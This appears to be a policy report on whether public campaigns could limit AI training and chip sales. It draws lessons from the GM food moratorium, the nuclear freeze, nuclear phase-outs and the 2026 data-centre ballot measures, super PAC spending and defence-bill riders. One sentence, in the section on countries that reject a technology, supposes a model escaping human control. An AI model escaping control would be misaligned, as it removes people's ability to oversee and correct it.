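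The halt began in June 1999, when Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Ministers needed 62 of their 87 votes to approve a disputed product, so 26 votes could block it, and the five countries had 30. The Commission had legal power to approve products when ministers were deadlocked, but did not use it until 2004. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary from the US trade office (USTR), dates the moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. Nobody ever formally adopted it, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

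The movement managed this without winning over most of the public. Gaskell found that opponents of GM food rose from 20% of Europeans interviewed in 1996 to 24% in 1999, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. By 1999 more than half of respondents had mixed views or none. Among those with a clear and consistent view, opponents rose from 39% to 53%. A committed minority was enough because hardly anyone would defend the product. GM food offered shoppers no obvious benefit, while medicines made with modified bacteria stayed popular.

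AI companies are better placed, since many people already use their products. As Harrison points out, a limit on training future models would leave existing ones in use. But a company can promise people a better model next year, and Gaskell's results for medicines suggest that people will tolerate some risk for a benefit they can picture.

Researchers disagree about why the campaign worked. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers the structure of the industry a primary reason. Levidow emphasises that campaigners tied GM crops to a wider dislike of industrial farming, which brought together small farmers, consumer groups and environmentalists. Harrison emphasises the trigger events, Green parties in government, and the freedom of national governments to act alone.

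Europe's approval system probably mattered most. Companies needed official consent for every new product, so opponents could win by getting a few governments to withhold it. In the United States, where the same companies faced weaker rules, farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops by 2018, compared with roughly 0.1 million in Europe.

The restrictions have lasted. The EU resumed approvals in 2004, after tightening its rules, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the moratorium in 2006, but few European farmers took up the crops. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201 to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026). Plants with more extensive changes remain under the GM rules (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026), and national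 governments can still ban their cultivation (The Brussels Times, *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*).

Most scientists regard approved GM foods as no riskier than conventional ones, and Harrison agrees that Europe over-regulated them. The campaign against GM foods is evidence that protest can stop a technology even when there is no good reason to stop it.

### The nuclear freeze

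In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough to put to voters, and organisers in western Massachusetts did so that November as an advisory question. One organiser told WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that the ballot had been a "marvelous tool for educating people", because it gave them a reason to hold house meetings and rallies. The question passed, including in most of the area's towns that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day.

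The movement then grew quickly. The National Academies recount that on 10 March 1982 senators and representatives from both parties introduced identical freeze resolutions in Congress. In June between 700,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York. By the end of the year voters in nine states had passed freeze referendums, and polls commonly put national support above 70%. The historian Lawrence Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* how church, professional and labour organisations joined in.

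Congress moved more slowly, and what it passed was weaker. In August 1982 the House rejected an immediate freeze by 204 to 202. In May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but only after adding an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution called on the president to negotiate a freeze, which he opposed. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, with support from some members who had just voted for the freeze. The Republican-controlled Senate set the resolution aside in October by 58 to 40.

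The freeze movement had a real but limited influence on the MX missile. In December 1982 Congress held up money for the missile, which Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. Reagan eventually got 50 of the 100 missiles he wanted.

The White House tried hard to regain public support. From the spring of 1982, a group of its officials worked to counter the freeze campaign's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which offered frightened voters protection without limiting American weapons. He also began telling protesters "I'm with you". In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and lost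 49 states, though mostly for other reasons.

Historians still argue about what the nuclear freeze movement achieved. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) credits it with creating the conditions for Reagan to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Peterson's *Peace through strength* (2011) finds problems on both sides of the debate. Histories of Reagan mostly play down the political threat the movement posed, and former members wrote much of the literature on the freeze.

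Some of the best evidence that protesters influenced policy comes from a proposal that officials may not have expected to succeed. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to the History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had taken the idea from protesters' banners and was using it to undercut them. Six years later the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the principle, and the two countries went on to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. European protesters supplied the idea, but the treaty also needed a Soviet leader who wanted one, which fits Harrison's low estimate of 5 to 15 points.

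One part of the freeze did become American law in 1992, when Congress attached a nine-month halt to nuclear testing to a spending bill and President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed it. Successive presidents kept the halt going for more than 30 years. Senator Mark Hatfield, one of its sponsors, had also introduced the 1982 freeze resolution. By 1992 the Cold War was over, Russia had already paused its own tests, and seismometers could detect any large explosion.

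### Nuclear power in Germany and Austria

Germany's campaign against nuclear power took nearly half a century. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the plant was never finished. Activists helped found the Green party in 1980, and the Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The two parties formed a government in 1998 and passed a law to phase out the country's reactors.

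In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years, which was worth around €73 billion in extra profit to energy companies. Opponents planned a human chain from the Neckarwestheim plant to Stuttgart for 12 March 2011, shortly before a state election. The Fukushima accident in Japan began on 11 March, and about 60,000 people joined the chain the next day.

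Merkel suspended the extension within three days. On 27 March the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a German state for the first time, ending 58 years of conservative government there. In June the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. The government paid the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

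Fukushima explains the timing of Germany's nuclear phase-out, but many governments kept their reactors after the same accident. Germany also had a party that could win over conservative voters, an existing phase-out law to return to, and an election 16 days after the accident. Comparative research on Western Europe's anti-nuclear movements likewise found that political opportunities were crucial to how far each movement could block or slow nuclear power.

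Opponents of nuclear power in Austria won a ban without an accident to help them. The government had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, and in November 1978 it held a referendum on whether to switch it on. Voters rejected the plan by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and parliament banned nuclear power the next month. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote no. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, after the ban had passed. The Chernobyl disaster later made the existing ban very hard to reverse.

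### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the warning, and the United States banned most CFC sprays later that decade. After scientists reported a hole in the layer in 1985, governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

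Campaigners helped, especially with the early bans, but conditions were unusually favourable. Scientists advising the American government largely agreed on the danger. DuPont, the leading CFC producer, expected to sell substitutes and came to support the treaty. By one estimate, the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion from following it alone, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Monitoring also worked. Scientists sampling the air later traced illegal CFC emissions to eastern China.

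AI has no equivalent substitute. A developer might sell narrower systems, but these wouldn't replace a model that can do most kinds of office work. Researchers also disagree far more about the risk.

### Organising before a trigger event

Harrison argues that groups should build their organisations before a trigger event, because those that already exist gain the most from one. They have members to call on, people to speak to reporters, and a demand ready. The event does not have to be a disaster or involve the technology itself. Anti-GM groups, for example, had been organising since the 1980s, so they were ready to use both the BSE crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

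Harrison supports the argument with *Social Change and Protests* (Apollo Surveys, 2023), a survey of 120 academics who study social movements. They rated the ability to "mobilise and scale quickly in response to external events" as the most important organisational factor in a movement's success. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the academics were giving opinions and were not asked whether groups founded before an event do better than groups founded in response to it.

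Comparing how different countries responded to Fukushima is a better test, though a rough one. Italian opponents had already secured a referendum on the government's nuclear plans, and that June 94% voted against them. France had seen large anti-nuclear protests in the 1970s but kept its reactors, which supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. Japan shut its reactors for safety checks and began restarting them in 2015. So an existing movement helps, but Germany and Italy also had a vote coming within months, while public fear was still high.

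The nuclear freeze movement, by contrast, had its Senate vote too early. The Senate set the freeze resolution aside three weeks before about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, in November 1983.

The practical advice for AI groups is to prepare a bill and find sponsors before the next incident, as well as to recruit members. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 drew enormous attention but no large street protests, and the OpenAI incidents of 2026 are a further test of whether attention leads to protest.

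### Money and strategic value

The main objection to these comparisons is that none of the industries was as rich as AI or as important to national power. Monsanto was worth about $25 billion in the late 1990s and spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998. American biotechnology companies spent around $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Harrison thought in 2023 that AI lobbying was probably no larger than that, but Leading the Future has since raised a nine-figure fund. The chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost over $40 billion at an illustrative $25,000 each. That is about ten times the world's GM seed sales in 1999, adjusted for inflation.

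German energy companies lost despite the €73 billion at stake, so money did not decide every case. But they were defending existing plants in one country, and Germany could replace the electricity. AI companies can tell legislators that stopping would give China a general advantage.

Harrison answers that countries have given up militarily valuable technologies before. Sweden could build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s, but it abandoned the idea by 1968, after grassroots groups helped turn the public and the ruling Social Democrats against it. In Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. The test site closed two years later, and by 1995 the newly independent country had given up the weapons it inherited.

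These cases show that countries sometimes give up a technology despite its military value, but they are weak evidence of what the United States would do. Swedish leaders worried about the cost and doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone. Kazakhstan received American money and technical help, and Russia controlled the warheads' launch codes. Neither country was giving up a lead over its main rival.

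The halt to nuclear testing is a closer match, because the United States was stopping something it did well. But it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, so it gave up less than a leading AI developer would. Biological weapons show the risk of a ban without inspections. The United States renounced them in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built an enormous programme that inspectors had no right to visit.

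The United States dropped out of a race with Britain, France and the Soviet Union to build a supersonic airliner in 1971, when Congress stopped funding the project after spending about $1 billion on it. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against the aircraft, but it was also over budget and had serious technical problems. Congress could end the project by no longer paying for it, which would do little to stop AI companies that raise their own money.

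### What the cases predict for chips and training

Advanced chips are physical goods, like missiles and reactors, so the cases suggest that governments could enforce limits on them. Military rivalry with China helps the case for keeping chips from China, but it would make a cap on sales to all buyers harder to adopt. The nuclear freeze campaign suggests that such a cap could be very popular and still stall in Congress until China accepted a similar one. The 1992 halt to nuclear testing suggests that a cap would have a better chance if China had already paused, inspectors could check compliance, and supporters could attach the measure to a bill the president needed.

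Limits on training look harder still. European governments could stop GM crops by withholding approvals that the law already required. American developers need no approval to train a model, so opponents have to win a new statute first. A licensing law could therefore do more for people who want a pause than a popular resolution calling for one. Once developers needed a licence to train, campaigners could press officials to refuse it, although an administration friendly to developers could just as easily approve every application.

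Without a licensing law, a campaign to limit AI would most likely end as the nuclear freeze campaign did. Legislators would endorse a limit without enacting it, the administration would adopt some of the movement's language, and developers would keep training models. A disaster could change that as quickly as Fukushima changed German nuclear policy, if a bill were ready and an election were near.

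Countries where these campaigns succeeded still use products of the technology they rejected. European farmers feed their animals imported GM soya, and Austria buys electricity from neighbours with nuclear plants. If the United States halted training, companies there could likewise rent models trained abroad. That might satisfy someone who objects to a local data centre, but a model that escapes human control would be dangerous wherever it was trained.

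## Using elections and local ballot measures

Legislators can ignore a poll more safely than a lost election, so the midterms of 3 November 2026 are the best test so far of whether concern about AI affects how people vote. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and supporters of restrictions won 40. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out that these measures were the closest AI came to being on the ballot. None concerned training runs or chip sales.

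### What the data centre measures did

Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have permitted or endorsed them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before large industrial projects were approved, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

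| What voters decided | Contests | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine 3 |
| Approved rules on zoning, local votes or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Approved an advisory statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois 2 |
| Rejected a rezoning or other permission | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
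| Rejected an advisory statement of support | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | North Dakota 1 |

Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests. In six of them, voters rejected a proposal that favoured building, including four rezonings in the city of Wilmington, though the Cato Institute describes all 21 as restrictions that passed. According to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), the restrictive side won 53% of the vote in the township of Sprigg, its narrowest Ohio result, and 87% in the villages of Perry and Monroeville.

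Ohio's partial bans mostly apply to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. A site of that size could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about two weeks, but a 2026 frontier run would take it almost nine years. Such a ban therefore keeps frontier training out of the town that adopts it, but the developer can build in another town.

The contests clustered in Ohio partly because companies are building so much there. WVXU counts more than 200 projects planned or under construction, the fifth-highest number of any state. A statewide coalition, Conserve Ohio, also contributed by helping more than a dozen communities draft their measures. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local measures nationwide for the year, so the campaign spread within months.

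The places that voted are not representative of the United States. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Residents are most likely to collect signatures where a developer has already upset them. But opposition is also common elsewhere. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers described in Talking Points Memo (2026), 65% opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans.

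Many of the measures will also have less effect than the headlines suggest. Nine were advisory, including the one in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% favoured restrictions. In Ohio, projects that already have permits will largely go ahead. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects approved projects from later rules, and that existing sites may become more valuable as new ones become harder to build. A local ban could therefore benefit a company that already has data centres.

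WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reported that voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, after they approved a data centre for Meta. At least 70% voted against each. In Urbana, 73% voted to remove the mayor. These recalls are probably a stronger warning to other politicians than the bans, because they show that a single decision about AI infrastructure can end a career, at least in a small city.

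### What voters objected to

Electricity bills came up most often in local reporting. Ohioans told WVXU that they were already cutting their spending and feared their bills would rise further. They also complained about noise, pollution, water use and officials who had kept projects secret. In northern Florida, an organiser for Black Voters Matter told Mother Jones that people he canvassed nearly always mentioned utility bills and data centres.

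In the August survey, people explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, distrust of AI or the industry at 13%, and utility costs at 10%. Utility costs ranked much higher in Quinnipiac's March poll, which read people a list of reasons, and it is easier to agree with a reason than to think of one. It is therefore unclear how much utility costs matter, but people in the August survey cited local harms far more often than worries about AI.

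Some objections don't fit neatly into either group. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that explaining how data centres support satellite navigation and Netflix did little to win them over. They said those services already worked and asked why more data centres were needed.

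### Rating every issue or naming one

Poll results seem to conflict on how much AI and data centres mattered to voters in the congressional elections. In the exit poll that the research firm SSRS conducted for CNN and other news organisations, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. In Cygnal's post-election poll, 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest figure for any issue.

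Both results can be right, because the questions measure different things. SSRS asked voters to rate AI on its own, and a voter could call any number of issues crucial. Cygnal's figure counts only people who put AI ahead of everything else. If 60 out of 100 voters care most about prices and the other 40 care most about corruption, but 56 of the 100 also consider AI a major factor, AI scores 56% on SSRS's question and zero on Cygnal's.

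Other pollsters found the same split:

| Poll | What it asked | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| SSRS, for CNN and others | How much AI and data centres affected the vote | 23% crucial, 33% major factor |
| Reuters/Ipsos, eve of the election | How important it is to limit data centres | 42% very or most important |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
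| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% |

The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked the same registered voters about limits on data centres and about the top issue in deciding their vote. Although 42% rated the limits highly, 48% said their top issue was the cost of living, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026).

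SSRS also asked voters to choose the country's top issue, and 39% chose the economy and 32% the state of democracy, according to Correio Braziliense's *Economia e democracia foram os temas mais importantes para americanos nas eleições* (2026). These results don't measure voters' concern about AI, because AI was not among the six options listed in Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*.

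Rating questions make almost everything look important, so the 56% should be compared with the figures for other issues. CBS News (2026) reported that around nine in ten voters called corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that more than half called corruption "crucial", more than twice the share for AI. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who cared only about a noisy data centre nearby would have given the same answer as one afraid of superintelligence.

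AI's rating was also no higher where the local campaigns were strongest. In Ohio, 55% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor, compared with 57% in Texas, 53% in Mississippi and 56% nationally. This may be because most Ohioans live outside the 18 communities that voted on data centres.

Asking voters to name their top issue can also understate how much they care about other issues. Christian Britschgi argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that voters' main complaint about data centres is the price of electricity, so many who are angry about them will tell a pollster that their top issue is the cost of living. That is plausible, but it makes their anger less useful for limiting AI training, because a politician could satisfy these voters by lowering their bills.

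A legislator can treat the 1% as a rough guide to how many people might choose a candidate because of AI. In a House race with 300,000 voters, that is 3,000 people. If all of them switched from one party to the other, the margin would change by two percentage points, but many would have voted the same way anyway. The 56% is a guide to how many people might pay attention if an opponent ran advertisements about the legislator's record on AI. It doesn't show how many would change their vote or which policy they favour.

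A ballot measure avoids this problem because voters decide a single issue. Someone who ranks data centres tenth among national issues can still vote against one. In a race for Congress, candidates also have positions on prices, immigration and Donald Trump, and most voters care more about those. An issue can therefore win 40 contests out of 41 on its own and hardly affect how people vote for Congress.

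### Candidates who ran against data centres

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. Gina Hinojosa, who also drew on the issue, defeated Texas governor Greg Abbott. Manny Rutinel centred his campaign on his record of promoting state AI laws as a Colorado legislator and won a seat in the House, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

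These victories are weak evidence that the issue won votes, because Democrats were winning in most places. About two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and the war with Iran was unpopular. Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) reported that the polling firm J.L. Partners attributed 10 points of the 15-point swing toward the Democrats to turnout and only 5 to people changing sides. Data centres may also have affected turnout, but a third of voters said the economy or the cost of living drove their vote, and no other issue exceeded 9%.

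The August survey offers some evidence that opposition to data centres affects how people vote. Among opponents of data centres, 48% intended to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. The association remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether people chose Democrats because they disliked data centres or disliked data centres because Trump had praised them.

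Britschgi noted, however, that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. He attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which left Democrats with little to attack. Abbott and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, both became more sceptical as the election approached. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new issue. Nobody has shown that the issue decided a federal race.

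Republican voters are the clearest sign of the limits of electoral pressure. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most of them opposed a data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. This loyalty does not hurt the movement if Republican legislators share their voters' view, but legislators who disagree can probably keep their seats anyway.

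### Money on both sides

The industry-backed network Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The network wants a single national framework for AI in place of differing state laws. It works through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its super PAC American Mission supports Republicans, and another, Think Big, supports Democrats.

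Its main opponents were Public First and Guardrails Alliance, which both support stricter rules. Anthropic backs Public First, which is not the London polling company of the same name.

| Candidate | Outside spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | $8 million against, by Leading the Future | Lost the primary |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | $4.8 million for, by American Mission and Building the Future | Lost her Senate seat |
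| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | More than $1.6 million for, by a Public First committee | Won the primary |
| Melissa Bean, Democrat, Illinois | More than $1 million for, by Leading the Future | Won the primary |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | More than $500,000 for, by American Mission; more than $1 million against, by Guardrails Alliance | Lost the general election |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | More than $500,000 for, by American Mission | Lost the general election |
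| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California | More than $1 million against, by Guardrails Alliance | Lost his House seat |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | More than $300,000 for, by Think Big | Kept his House seat |

Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many don't know the candidates. It spent $27.38 million on them, according to a TechCrunch tally summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Bores, its most important target, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He may have lost for other reasons, but any state legislator considering a similar bill now knows that it can attract $8 million in opposition. A bill that limited training, which the RAISE Act doesn't do, could attract even stronger opposition.

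The network did much worse in competitive general elections. Graham lost in South Carolina with 46.5% of the vote, though the state had voted for Trump by 18 points in 2024. Most of the network's other candidates won, but Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reported that the network had given most of its money to people already expected to win. Their wins are therefore weak evidence that the money affected the results, though it may still buy their goodwill.

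The other side's record is also mixed. Several Republicans backed by a Public First affiliate lost. Guardrails Alliance could count the defeats of Gomez and Flint as successes, and it spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener was leading when TechCrunch published its tally. His race and Rutinel's suggest that candidates with a record of regulating AI can still do well, even though Bores lost.

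Accounts of "Big Tech" losing the election often include much larger sums. The Straits Times' *US midterms* puts Elon Musk's spending above $445 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. These donors also have interests in cryptocurrency, rockets, taxes and much else, so the defeat of their candidates does not show what voters think of AI policy.

In the local contests, technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1, according to the activist group Data Center Resistance. The group has a reason to emphasise the imbalance, but even a much smaller one would suggest that it is hard to change voters' minds about a nearby data centre by spending money. Spending may be more effective on compute thresholds, which few voters have an opinion about.

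Haworth, of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, thinks Leading the Future's purpose was to intimidate legislators into avoiding AI safety. If that works, legislators won't introduce some bills, and election results won't show the effect. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates backed by the industry. But OpenAI's Greg Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September, so the industry's budget has limits.

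### From a local data centre to a limit on training

People who want to limit training hope that voters who reject a data centre will go on to oppose what companies do inside it. There is some evidence for a connection. The CBS exit poll found that voters who think AI is harmful tend to oppose a local data centre, while those who expect it to help are more open to one. Majorities in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi said AI would hurt society. Few of Cygnal's respondents had voted on the issue of AI, but they still placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

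The AI Policy Institute's earlier survey also suggests that some voters care about rules for AI as well as the data centre site. The share who wanted no new local data centres was 19 points lower when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails than when it was unregulated ones.

However, people can think AI is harmful without wanting to stop a training run. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from young union members who feared for their careers and from voters who felt they were losing control of their world. Limits on training might slow the changes that worry them, but so might rules on layoffs. Fighting a data centre could also lead people to dislike AI, rather than the other way round.

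The reasons voters give are stronger evidence against a connection. They cite bills, water and noise, which depend on where a data centre is and how it gets its power. A company can deal with all three without training a smaller model, by building in a remote area, bringing its own generators or paying for new power lines. An industry group called Infrastructure for America responded to the Ohio votes with a voluntary pledge to avoid straining local power and water supplies. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the opposition in Upper Sandusky, said she did not oppose AI in general but objected to how the industry treated local communities.

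Developers can also go abroad. Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, although Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build overseas. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the local results when he called for a national ban on new data centres, which is the aim of his moratorium bill. A national ban would make it harder to move a project from one American town to another. But Mamo, whose party had benefited from the backlash, warned against treating local votes as a national mandate, because some areas want the investment.

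The local campaigns may be more useful as a model than as a source of supporters. Residents wrote their own laws and put them to a vote without waiting for a legislature. Americans can't do this at the federal level, but about half the states allow citizens' initiatives. California is one of them, and several leading developers are based there, so campaigners could in principle ask its voters to limit training. Congress could override the limit, and developers could move their training to another state.

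Statewide ballot measures would need far more organisation than town ones. Conserve Ohio wants a state constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts. An earlier version needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 2026 and did not reach the ballot, despite hostility to data centres across the state. The group is now aiming for 2027.

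## Getting chip restrictions through Congress

Restrictions on selling AI chips to China have come closer to becoming federal law than any limit on training, although nobody asked voters about chip sales in November 2026. The restrictions' sponsors have tried twice to pass them as part of the annual defence bill. In December 2025, congressional leaders left the GAIN AI Act out of the bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. A year later, leaders agreed to include three other bills, the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts.

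### How a must-pass bill works

Most bills never get a floor vote, so sponsors look for a bill that Congress is sure to pass and ask its managers to attach theirs as a rider. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorises military spending. Congress has passed one every year for at least half a century. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, called the 2025 act "the last train leaving the station", according to Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025).

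A rider normally goes through five steps:

1. The armed services committee in each chamber writes its own version of the defence bill.
2. Sponsors try to get their text into one of the versions. In the Senate they often use the manager's amendment, a large bundle of changes that the committee chair assembles.
3. Each chamber votes on its version. In the Senate, 60 votes are usually needed to begin and end debate.
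4. Senior members of both chambers negotiate a single text. If a rider concerns another committee's subject, they usually also seek the consent of that committee's leaders. Export controls belong to the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House.
5. Both chambers vote on the whole text, and the president signs or vetoes all of it.

A rider is most likely to be dropped at the fourth step, because a few people make the decision in private and any of them can hold up a provision without casting a recorded vote against it. Eastland reported that the White House also typically lobbies for its final changes at this step. By the fifth step, a company that objects to one provision has to persuade legislators to reject the entire defence bill.

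### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

In September 2025 Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, put Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act into his manager's amendment. White House AI adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to remove it. Officials feared that giving American customers first refusal would undermine their plan to sell American chips around the world, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

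The senators kept GAIN in their defence bill and passed the bill in October by 77 to 20, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. Because the vote was on the whole bill, it is weak evidence of how many senators cared about GAIN. The House version had no comparable provision, as CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* pointed out, so the negotiators had to decide whether to keep it.

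Nvidia opposed the bill, but Microsoft and Amazon, two of its largest customers, supported it because it would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers, according to TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. AI safety advocates and legislators worried about China also supported it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass, a conservative think tank, wrote to senators asking them to keep the provision.

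Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Eastland reported that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, or about $1.1 million an hour, so the lobbying cost less than five hours of those sales.

By 20 November, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject GAIN, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Huang visited Washington on 3 December, and the same day Bloomberg reported that negotiators had left GAIN out of the defence act. Trump signed the act on 18 December.

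The White House did not get everything it wanted from the same negotiations. Sacks and a group of technology companies had sought a rider blocking state AI laws, but the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). In both disputes, the side opposing an addition to the bill won. A rider's sponsors need nearly everyone in the negotiation to agree, while an opponent may need only one powerful ally to block it. The defence bill is therefore a harder route to new limits than its nickname suggests.

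### From the H200 decision to the Senate text

On 8 December 2025, five days after the news about GAIN, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the formal rule on 13 January 2026, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

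Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December. In mid-January, conservative influencers began attacking it online as an attempt to constrain Trump. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found that two of the posts contained the same typo, "Al" with a lower-case L instead of "AI", which suggests that both writers copied from one source. Mast accused the influencers of taking money to repeat Nvidia's arguments, but the Daily Caller News Foundation noted that there was no direct evidence of a paid campaign.

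The posts had little effect on the committee, which approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January. Two Republicans, Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, voted no, and a third, Darrell Issa, voted present. Democrats had won a two-year ban on sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China in a bipartisan deal, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

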